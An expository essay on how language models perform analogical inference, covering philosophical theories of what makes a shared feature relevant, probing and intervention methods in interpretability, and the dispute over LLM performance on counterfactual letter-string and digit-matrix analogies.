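# Interpreting analogical reasoning in language models: relevant features and spurious similarities

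## What an analogical inference is and how a language model represents text

An analogical inference carries a conclusion from one case, the source, to another, the target, because the two have something in common. For example, scientists test drugs on rats because rats and humans share a good deal of physiology, so a drug's effect on rats is some guide to its effect on people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce such conclusions, but a correct conclusion doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have relied on a similarity that bears on the conclusion, or on one that merely happens to accompany the right answer. Researchers try to determine which it used by testing models' answers, reading and altering the numbers models compute on the way to an answer, and controlling what models learn in training.

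### Three forms of analogy

Early psychological work on analogy used four-term problems. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) gives the example "horse is to donkey as wolf is to", which people tend to complete with "fox", because a fox stands to a wolf roughly as a donkey stands to a horse. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives language models problems of the same form, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the right continuation is "George Orwell". The two pairs share a relation, a link between two things, in this case "author of". The novels need not be alike.

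A model can solve this problem without using an analogy. If *1984* is closely enough associated with Orwell in the training text, the model may need only the words "1984 is to". Lee and colleagues therefore excluded every problem that a model could solve from those words alone, or with "Jane Austen" deleted from the prompt. They also kept only problems for which the model could name both authors when asked directly, so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect ignorance about the books.

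Whole stories can also be analogous. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, one person misses a train but runs into a dear friend, and another gets injured but comes back stronger. The stories share few words, but they match because in each a setback leads to something good. The missed train corresponds to the injury because each is the setback. Gentner defines analogy this way, as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. To make the task hard, Lee and colleagues offered the model a competing story that shared many nouns with the source story but not its plot. Shared nouns are a form of surface similarity, which is likeness in words, topic or appearance that need not bear on the conclusion.

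The remaining form is an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays it out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The further feature is called the projected property. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms when he noticed that one, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Until then only morphine had done that. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The philosopher Thomas Reid used the same form of argument in 1785. He reasoned that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn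 on an axis and in several cases have moons, so they may also have living creatures.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Feature Resemblance* that the four-term problem also has this form if we treat each ordered pair, such as *Persuasion* and its author, as a single object that resembles another pair.

### One answer on two different grounds

Neither premise of the argument states whether the similarities are relevant to the projected property. Davies and Russell illustrate the problem in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* with John's car and Bob's car, both 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks. If John's car is worth about $3,500, that is a good indication that Bob's is too, but if John's is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is red. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why the inference about price is good. The difference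 comes from the reasoner's background knowledge about which features go with which properties.

Davies and Russell keep the similarity fixed and vary the conclusion, but for studying language models it is more useful to keep the conclusion fixed and vary the similarities it depends on. Suppose that both cars are red, and that two models each read a description of John's car with its price and a description of Bob's car without one. Both models answer $3,500, but one model's answer depends on the shared make, year and condition, while the other's depends on the shared paint color. Make, year and condition are relevant features here because they bear on whether the target has the projected property. The paint color is a spurious similarity, meaning a shared feature that affects the model's conclusion without bearing on whether the target has that property.

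The two answers are equally correct, so we can't use them to tell the models apart, but the models' answers for a third car might differ. Given a red pickup truck of another make, the model that relies on paint would again output $3,500.

Even a superficial similarity can support a correct analogical inference, as the curve of a mouse's tail did in Schaumann's case. Similar relations can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Both relations hold between a thing and itself, hold in both directions, and, if they link A to B and B to C, also link A to C. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do.

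### Following a prompt through a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Their basic operation is next-token prediction, which means computing which piece of text is likely to follow a given text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it gives high probability to the continuations that occur in real text.

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers. At first, the list for "Austen" contains no information about the other words in the prompt.

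The lists then go through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those the layer below produced. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where l is the layer number. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A small image-processing transformer that Huang and Chang (2025) examined in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. Large language models have dozens of layers and thousands of numbers per state.

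Inside a layer, attention heads copy information from some token positions to others, and a separate component then reworks the list at each position by itself. An attention head working on the last token gives every token in the prompt a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' lists in those proportions. In Xu and colleagues' simplified notation:

weights = softmax(XᵀZx / √d)

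output = V · X · weights

Here X contains the lists of all the tokens, x is the list of the last token, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns scores into weights. During training, the model learns the matrix Z, which determines which tokens get high scores, and the matrix V, which determines what the head takes from them. If the weights were 0.7 for "Austen", 0.2 for "1984" and 0.1 in total for the other tokens, the head's output would be mostly what V extracts from the state at "Austen". A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

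In these models a token receives information only from itself and from tokens before it. The state at "Persuasion" can therefore never contain anything about Austen, while the state at "Austen" can combine both names and, with them, the relation between the two. Lee and colleagues' results fit this picture. When they stopped the last token from drawing on "Jane Austen" or on "1984", accuracy fell noticeably, mainly when they did so in the middle-to-upper layers. Cutting the last token off from "Persuasion" made little difference, presumably because whatever mattered about the novel had already moved on to the next name. (The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.)

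After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into one score for every token in its vocabulary. If "George" has the highest score, the model adds "George" to the prompt and runs the computation again to get "Orwell".

That last step throws a great deal away, since thousands of numbers go in and a single token comes out. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts the loss as an inequality. Write Z for the correct answer (no relation to the matrix above), R for the final hidden state, S for the scores of the candidate answers and Ẑ for the candidate with the highest score. If H stands for remaining uncertainty, then

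H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

Each step can lose information about the correct answer but cannot add any. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary model that always chooses the same option, even though the score of the other option reveals the correct answer every time.

### Information that is present, used or relevant

A hidden state can thus contain something that never appears in the answer, which is one reason to separate three questions that discussions of language models often conflate. All three apply to the paint on the two cars.

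| Question | For the two red cars | Evidence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present in the model? | Can one read the paint colour off the hidden states? | Probes and other readings of hidden states |
| Does the model use it? | Does the price change when the paint changes? | Tests that vary one feature of the prompt; interventions on hidden states |
| Ought it to decide the case? | Does paint bear on what a used car is worth? | Theory and facts about the subject; experiments in which researchers write the training data and so fix what goes with what |

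*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinctions for both brains and machines, using the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may contain detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a form that other parts of the brain could easily use, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find the food. The brain may also contain information that would help, but that doesn't affect what the rat does.

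Researchers usually test whether hidden states contain a piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from those states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where a model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The final layer therefore contained the information, but it is harder to say where the model failed to use it, because the candidate scores may have contained it too, as in the imaginary model above. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. Baker and colleagues note that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that a simple linear readout cannot extract.

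To find out whether a model uses information, a researcher has to change something and observe the effect. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful probe supports the claim that the information can be decoded from a given layer. An intervention such as activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from another input. It supports the claim that changing this part changes the output under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the part is *the* mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts.

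Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. Both happened in Huang and Chang's image model, which counted squares and rectangles. In its final layers, probes read the total count from the positions of individual objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes could read little from the same positions, but patching them could flip the answer. This was one small vision model tested on artificial pictures, so the result shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how common it is in language models.

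In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, as it judged factual statements after being instructed to answer wrongly. They took an existing probe for truth and split the model's hidden states into thousands of separate features. The features the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The larger figures are partly due to selection, since Tiwari and colleagues had picked those features for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative, but the probe's list ignored how active each feature was,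 and a selection that took activity into account flipped 17.6%.

Interventions can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later parts of a model partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head, so the head may matter even if disabling it has little effect. Even a large effect does not show what the head was doing. Similarly, if erasing the state at "Austen" ruins the answer about *1984*, the state may have carried the relation "author of", or only the fact that the answer should be a person's name.

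Whether information should decide the case depends on the world and on the property being inferred, and this can change while the model stays the same. Baker and colleagues' rat would have good reason to attend to the texture of the walls if it wanted to climb out of the maze. The colour of John's car is irrelevant to the price of Bob's but highly relevant to which touch-up paint Bob should buy. Relying on irrelevant information is also different from misrepresenting it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's proposal that a state should count as representing something only if it could also misrepresent it. A model that prices cars by their paint can represent the colour correctly and still have no good reason for the price.

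For this reason, no measurement inside a model can establish whether a similarity is relevant. A complete record of Schaumann's brain in 1934 might have shown that his conjecture about meperidine came from the curved tails, but tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and people were needed to show that the tails were a good guide.

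## What makes a shared feature relevant

Schaumann needed those tests because nobody knew in 1934 whether a drug that curls a mouse's tail would also dull pain. We already know which features of a used car are relevant to its price. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out what such knowledge consists of.

### Counting similarities

On the simplest account, an inference from one case to another gets better the more the two have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that the second has any other property of the first. But he required that we know a good deal about both things, so he dismissed Reid's argument about life on other planets.

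Mill's number of similarities depends on how we count them. Matching red paint might be one similarity between two cars, or three if we list the doors, the roof and the bonnet separately. Someone who wants the argument to succeed will tend to make the longer list. The number is also the same whichever property we project, so we can't use it to distinguish the inference about the Mustangs' price from the one about their paint.

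The philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) points out in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", that any two things share some property and no two things share all their properties. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If having a property just means belonging to some class of things, then in a universe of n things every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Suppose the universe contains only John's car, Bob's car and a teapot. The two cars share two properties, because both belong to the class of those two cars and to the class of all three things. By the same reasoning, John's car and the teapot also share two.

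In practice, people count only some shared properties, and Goodman's challenge is to say which ones should count. Answering "the important ones" doesn't settle this, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going. Once we say that two bags are similar in weight, the word "similar" adds nothing to saying that they weigh the same.

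*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) concedes much of this but argues that it is no reason to give up on similarity, since psychologists have models of it that work. In one of them, by Amos Tversky, the similarity of A to B rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

s(A, B) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights. The formula leaves f undefined, so Goodman's question becomes how to define it. In an analogical inference, the projected property narrows this question, because we can ask which shared features bear on that property. The theories that follow differ over what it means for a feature to bear on a property.

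### Causal connections

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, distinguished two kinds of relation in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Horizontal relations are similarities and differences between the two cases, such as the Earth having a moon and Mars having moons. Vertical relations hold within a single case, such as a causal link, if there is one, between the Earth's moon and life on Earth. Reid's list of similarities between the planets includes only horizontal relations. Whether it supports his conclusion depends on vertical relations, such as whether turning on an axis has anything to do with life.

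Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. The features the cases share must be causally connected to the projected property, and no known difference between the cases may remove something essential to that connection. She also required the cases to share some observable features, so that an analogy could not rest on mathematical form alone.

The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes Hesse's example of an argument that the Moon has people because it resembles the Earth, which has people. The argument would be strong if the features the Earth and the Moon share helped to cause the presence of people, and weak if the Moon's differences tended to prevent it. Hesse remarks in passing that the argument is stronger for Venus, which resembles the Earth more closely. But the surface of Venus is hotter than 400 °C, so by her own causal test the extra resemblance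 adds very little support.

On Hesse's account, background knowledge is knowledge of causes in the source and of differences in the target. People can reason well by analogy without knowing all of this. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew that the twelve properties and the attraction went together, but he knew of no causal connection between them. Mathematicians also reason well by analogy, and their analogies involve no causes.

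Norton also doubts that the causal test gives definite results. Hesse lists several rival theories of causation, including one on which causes merely accompany their effects and another on which causes necessitate them, and the test's result will sometimes depend on which theory is used. A causal connection also doesn't guarantee that an analogy will succeed. Lines on the surface of Mars looked like canals, and water is causally connected with canals, but Mars has no canals. This objection seems too strong to me in only one respect, which is that under any theory of relevance, a good inference from incomplete evidence can still turn out false.

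### Connected systems of relations

Gentner looks for the answer in the form of a reasoner's knowledge. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which link two or more things ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Some relations link whole statements, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. Gentner calls these higher-order relations. Her theory describes how people interpret an analogy once they have matched the things in the source with the things in the target:

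1. They drop the attributes.
2. They try to carry the relations over.
3. Among the relations, they prefer those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

Her main example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, which matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. People do not conclude from it that the nucleus is yellow. The sun is also hotter and more massive than the planets. These two relations have the same form, but only the second carries over, because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system with distance, attraction and revolution. If a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet.

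The theory fits experiments in which people predict something new about the target. They tend to choose a statement that follows from a causal system matching the source over an equally plausible one that matches the source on its own. The theory also explains why Lee and colleagues could make their story problems hard by offering a competing option with the same nouns but a different plot.

Systematicity is a less reliable test of whether an inference is *good*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes to simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and probably more favourable to life. But Antarctica matches present-day Mars more systematically, because both are freezing, so the systematicity principle favours life on Mars today over life on ancient Mars. The principle does not account for whether a feature helps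 to produce or prevent the projected property.

Surface similarity can also be the right evidence. Ancient Moche pots from the Peruvian Andes have marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today put similar marks on their pots to tell whose is whose in a shared kiln. Archaeologists have inferred that the Moche marks also indicated ownership, and this inference depends heavily on what the marks look like.

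Gentner states that her rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, not its content. Background knowledge still has an effect before the rules apply, because it shapes how a person represents each domain. To represent mass and revolution as parts of one system, a person has to know that mass affects which body revolves around which. Someone who thought that heat drove the planets would represent the solar system differently, and the same rules would carry the wrong relation over to the atom.

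### Determination rules

Davies and Russell wanted background knowledge that would make the conclusion certain without making the source useless. "Every 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback is worth about $3,500" would be too strong, since Bob could then price his own car without hearing about John's. It is enough for Bob to know that cars of the same make, model, design, engine, condition and year have the same value, whatever that value is. If F stands for those features and G for the value, he knows that

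for all x and y, F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y).

Davies and Russell call this a determination rule. When Q is a property that a thing either has or lacks, the rule takes the form "either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has Q". For example, a driver leaving San Francisco over the Golden Gate Bridge may assume that either all cars going that way pay a toll or none do. If the driver then sees one car pay, they can conclude that the rest must pay too.

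Davies and Russell built this into a logic program and asked it what language Jack speaks. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. The program's database also contains Giuseppe, who is Italian, male and six feet tall, and Jill, who is British, female and five feet ten. The program first looks for a rule about native language and finds that nationality determines it (Davies and Russell make an exception for the Swiss). It then looks up Jack's nationality, finds Jill, who is also British, and returns her language, English. Giuseppe has more in common with Jack than Jill does, but the program doesn't compare their heights.

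Often, though, we have no such rule. Schaumann didn't know all the factors that determine whether a drug relieves pain, and medical researchers test drugs on animals partly to discover effects that their theories didn't predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that finding and defending a determination rule is at least as hard as defending the original analogy. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* raises the related objection that the approach makes analogical reasoning purely deductive. Davies and Russell would answer that people often know what determines an answer long before they can predict it. Few of us could name the coach of a given student team, but we know that the school, the sport and the year determine who it is.

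A determination rule can also contain idle features. If make, model, engine and so on determine a car's value, then the same list with the colour added also determines it. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, therefore defines a feature F as relevant to G if F belongs to some set of features that determines G, and the set no longer determines G without F. Your zip code together with how nice your neighbours are determines which US state you live in, but the zip code alone is enough, so the neighbours' niceness is idle in this set. Zip codes don't cause people to live in a state, so this definition counts some features as relevant that Hesse's causal condition would exclude.

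Most rules of this kind have exceptions, as the one about nationality and language does, and for these Davies proposes a statistical version that he calls uniformity. Suppose that we land on an island and see a green bird of an unknown species, a "shreeble". How likely is the next shreeble to be green? That depends on how uniform species generally are in colour. Davies averages over the species we already know:

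U(G | F) = (1/p) Σ wᵢ · Pr{G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = Pᵢ}

Here F is the species, G is the colour, p is the number of known species P₁, P₂ and so on, and each weight wᵢ reflects how good our sample of that species is. Suppose we know ten species. In nine of them, all birds of the same species have the same colour, while in the tenth, two birds match only 10% of the time. With equal weights, the uniformity is (9 × 1 + 0.1)/10 = 0.91. If the tenth species is so common that it supplies 90% of the same-species pairs we have seen, averaging over pairs of birds instead gives 0.19. Davies prefers averaging over species here because the shreeble is a new species, and one very common variable species shouldn't dominate our expectations about it.

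### Two used cars in numbers

The yes-or-no form of the determination rule leads to a simple calculation. Suppose John's car sold for more than $3,000, as one used car in five does, and Bob wants to know the chance that his will too. Let b be the base rate, 0.2, and let r be the probability that the features the two cars share determine whether a car sells for more than $3,000, meaning that either all cars with those features do or none do.

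If the shared features settle it, Bob's car will go the same way as John's. If they don't, John's sale is no guide and the chance for Bob's car is just the base rate. Adding the two possibilities gives

P = r × 1 + (1 − r) × b = r + (1 − r)b.

John's sale doesn't itself change r if the chance of such a sale was b in either case. If the cars share make, model, year, engine and condition, r might be 0.9, and the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If they share only red paint, r is 0 and the probability stays at 0.2. Matching seat covers and air fresheners and two left-handed owners also leave it at 0.2. Mill's rule would give 0.9 for nine such matches out of ten.

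A property that is rare among the candidates makes a better test of whether a reasoner takes relevance into account. If nine used cars in ten sold for more than $3,000, irrelevant features would leave Bob with a probability of 0.9, and relevant ones would raise it only to 0.99. A reasoner who ignored relevance would look almost as good as one who didn't. The difference between the two answers is r(1 − b), which shrinks as the base rate b rises.

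Davies's measure of relevance makes a similar correction. It is the absolute difference between the uniformity and the chance that two things would match anyway. With b = 0.2, two cars chosen at random fall on the same side of $3,000 with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Paint is irrelevant, so cars with the same paint also match 68% of the time, and the relevance of paint is 0.68 − 0.68 = 0. For features with r = 0.9, the chance of a match is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.968, so their relevance is 0.968 − 0.68 = 0.288.

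The calculation can only raise the probability above the base rate, so it cannot account for a shared feature that counts against the projected property, such as the freezing temperatures on Mars. It also ignores differences, such as an accident that only Bob's car has been in.

### Connections that could carry over

Paul Bartha's theory in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) deals with both omissions. Bartha requires a good analogical argument to state a clear relationship that could hold more generally, and he breaks this into two conditions. First, the source must have a definite connection between the shared features and the projected property, which he calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so we must not know of any critical difference that would block it.

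His example starts from the fact that, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. The conjecture is that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would start from a proof of the result about rectangles and see what it uses. In one proof, the sides are a and b, so a fixed perimeter fixes their sum a + b, and the area is their product ab. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the rectangle with the largest area is a square.

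The proof uses the fact about sums and products, which also holds for three numbers. It doesn't use a rectangle's being flat or having four corners, so those differences from a box are irrelevant. For a box with sides a, b and c, a fixed surface area fixes the sum ab + bc + ca, and the square of the volume is the product (ab)(bc)(ca). The product is largest when ab, bc and ca are equal, which makes a, b and c equal too, so the conjecture is true. Hesse's ban on essential differences could have ruled it out at the start, since being flat seems essential to a rectangle. Bartha objects that what counts as essential depends on the argument.

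Bartha allows prior associations that are not causal, including correlations such as Franklin's. He also counts a preventing cause as a critical feature, so he can say that the cold weakens the inference from Antarctica to present-day Mars. The drawback is a heavy reliance on judgement. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* argues that terms such as "relevant" and "critical" remain ambiguous. The second condition is also easier to meet when we know less, because we then know of fewer critical differences. Bartha limits these problems by claiming only that an argument that meets his conditions shows that a hypothesis is worth investigating, not that it is probable.

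Norton thinks that no list of conditions can determine whether a shared feature is relevant. In his example, chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and report it as the melting point of bismuth in general. An inference of the same form about wax is fragile, because "wax" covers many different substances. A fact about chemical elements makes the bismuth inference good, and the form of the argument contributes nothing.

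Norton treats analogies the same way. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and watched them grow and join it. The same thing happens on Earth when the rising sun lights the peaks before the valleys, so Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains. According to Norton, the inference rests on what Galileo saw on the Moon and the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. The likeness to the Earth is a convenience, because Galileo could have made the same point with a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

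Physicists' comparison of an atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid illustrates how Norton would assess an analogy. In their textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf list similarities between the two, such as volumes roughly proportional to the number of particles, and some serious differences. They then derive predictions from the comparison and check them against measurements, rather than weighing one list against the other. The predictions are good for when a heavy nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but poor for the energy levels of excited nuclei.

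On Norton's view, background knowledge is knowledge of the local facts, and a person who doubts an inference should find out more. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal schema exists. But people tend to turn to analogy when the local facts are missing. Kenny Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that arguments by analogy typically belong to fields we don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Schaumann's evidence was a curved tail and a chemical resemblance. Norton would have advised running the tests, but Schaumann still needed some reason to run those tests before others.

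### Which similarities people use

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people choose between similarities when they know something about the property being inferred. *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning* (Heit and Rubinstein, 1994) reports three experiments on inferences from one category of animals to another. In the basic task, participants learned that one category had a property, then judged the probability that another category had it too.

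Sparrows and tigers can both be sources for inferences about a target, hawks. Sparrows are birds, so their bodies resemble those of hawks. Tigers have different bodies but hunt other animals, as hawks do. Participants drew stronger inferences to hawks from sparrows than from tigers when the property was anatomical, but the order reversed when it was behavioural. The animals were the same in both cases, so a fixed degree of similarity between each pair cannot explain the result.

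People could still be using similarity, despite this finding. Heit's *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction* applies Tversky's formula to effects of this kind. If the function f gives more weight to bodily features when the question is about anatomy and more to ways of life when it is about behaviour, the formula can yield both orders. This explanation fits the data, but something outside the formula has to set the weights. Participants presumably relied on their knowledge that species with a recent common ancestor tend to share organs and that animals that live by hunting tend to share habits. We can't determine from the experiments alone whether that knowledge took the form of causal beliefs, determination rules or a memory of what usually goes together.

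Similarity also has a large effect when people know little about the property. Heit (2000) lists similarity first in a table of standard results on inferences from single cases. Davies and Russell, who are otherwise critical of similarity, accept it as a useful guide when nobody knows which features are relevant.

### What a reasoner sensitive to relevance should do

Together these theories suggest four ways to tell whether a reasoner is sensitive to relevance. Each involves changing something and seeing whether the conclusion changes as it should. For John's and Bob's cars, starting from an estimate of $3,500 for Bob's:

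| What the reasoner should do | Example of a change | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore changes to irrelevant features | Bob's car is blue instead of red | The estimate stays at $3,500 |
| Respond to changes in relevant features | Bob's car is in poor condition | The estimate falls |
| Weigh the same feature differently for different properties | The question is which touch-up paint Bob needs | Colour now matters and condition doesn't |
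| Revise when background knowledge changes | Local buyers turn out to pay extra for red cars | Colour starts to matter for price |

Not every theory supports ignoring a car's paint when judging its value. In Gentner's terms, two Mustangs are literally similar, and literal similarity carries over most attributes, including colour and condition. Her rules for analogy would drop both. Davies and Russell's account can separate colour from condition if the reasoner has a rule about value. Someone who does not know what affects car prices might reasonably give the paint a little weight, so a small response to an irrelevant feature could reflect ignorance rather than carelessness.

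There is more disagreement about which features deserve a response. If a dealer puts a green sticker on every car worth more than $3,000, the sticker is relevant for Davies, because cars with the same sticker fall on the same side of $3,000. For Hesse it isn't, because stickers don't cause prices. Davies's reasoner judges prices better as long as only the dealer handles the stickers, but Hesse's does better if a prankster swaps them overnight. A test that changes a feature by rewriting a description should therefore make clear why the feature changed, or two sensible reasoners may respond differently.

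Heit and Rubinstein's participants met the third criterion when reasoning about animals, and the comparison of the nucleus with a drop of liquid shows why physicists must meet it too. A determination rule satisfies this criterion directly because it always concerns a particular property. Gentner's systematicity principle ranks relations by how well they connect with each other, so a new question changes the ranking only if it changes how the reasoner represents the cases. In a later theory of analogy, psychologist Keith Holyoak and philosopher Paul Thagard added the reasoner's purposes as a separate influence.

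Revision raises the question of whether an inference has to fit the facts or only what the reasoner believes. Until the mid-19th century, many scientists concluded that because heat seemed to flow like a fluid, it was also never created or destroyed. Hesse holds that the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. Norton treats whether the world supports a given inference as a matter of fact. That would mean this inference had no warrant even before the discovery, although he lets reasoners proceed from facts they have only conjectured. The same question arises for a language model. If someone falsely tells a model that red cars sell for more in Bob's town, and the model raises its estimate for Bob's red car, the revision is correct given what the model was told, but the estimate is still wrong.

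## Behavioural tests that set shared relations against surface similarity

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether it ignores irrelevant features by changing one in the prompt, such as the colour of Bob's car, and comparing the answers. If the answer does not change, the feature made no difference in that prompt, but it might in another.

Tests can also use prompts in which two features suggest different answers. Suppose the prompt gives the price of a red Mustang as $3,500 and of a blue pickup truck as $9,000, then asks about a blue Mustang. An answer near $3,500 is consistent with relying on the make, and one near $9,000 with relying on the colour.

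Both designs assume that the change doesn't make the problem harder in some other way. A dispute that began in 2022 has largely been about whether that assumption holds.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared people with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on four types of problem. GPT-3 had no training on these tasks and was given no solved examples beforehand.

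| Type of problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | a b c d becomes a b c e; what does i j k l become? (i j k m) | GPT-3 ahead on average |
| Digit matrices | Rows 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank (6) | GPT-3 ahead on average |
| Four-term analogies | Pairs linked by relations such as "opposite of" | GPT-3 level or ahead on most sets |
| Stories | Which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third? | People clearly ahead |

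Webb and colleagues invented the digit matrices for this study, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. GPT-3 also did well on problems that crossed from letters to words, such as changing "cold cool warm" in the same way that "a b c" changes to "a b d". The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

GPT-3's success with letter strings might have depended on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, which appeared often in its training text. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested this with an alphabet in a made-up order and with larger steps between letters. The relation "next letter" still applies in a made-up alphabet, so someone who has grasped it should still be able to solve the problems. People could, but GPT-3's accuracy fell significantly on every type of letter-string problem except removing a repeated letter. Martha Lewis and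 Melanie Mitchell reported a similar fall early in 2024.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also test counting, which language models were known to do badly. One of their problems uses an alphabet whose first ten letters are x y l k w b f z t n, followed by j r q a h v g m. In it, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to say what k w b f becomes. If positions are counted from zero, the last letter moves from position 15 to position 17. Moving the last letter of k w b f two places in the same way gives k w b t.

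To take counting out of the problem, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, write and run code. It usually used the code to find positions, without being told to. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without code and about as well as people with it. It did equally well with a second made-up alphabet that had not been published before, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. On one type of problem with steps of two, GPT-4 still got nine out of ten wrong, but it had not used code to measure the step in those nine, which also fits their explanation.

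Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. They argued that continuing a string in a made-up alphabet requires knowing which letter comes next, not its numbered position. When they tested this knowledge by asking for the next letter in such an alphabet, GPT-4 was right every time, even for letters that had moved. Yet on the simplest letter-string problems, GPT-4 averaged 45% across all the alphabets, while people averaged 75%.

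This check weakens the counting explanation, at least for steps of one. But naming the next letter on request is easier than comparing two strings and working out that "next letter" is the relevant relation. The experiment with code is also hard to interpret, because the code turned a strange alphabet into ordinary numbers and so removed the unfamiliarity along with the counting. GPT-4 could clearly find the relation in that form, but we can't tell which of the two changes helped.

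Lewis and Mitchell's results on digit matrices are harder to explain by counting. In the original problems, the blank is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions, which does not change the rule behind the matrix.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

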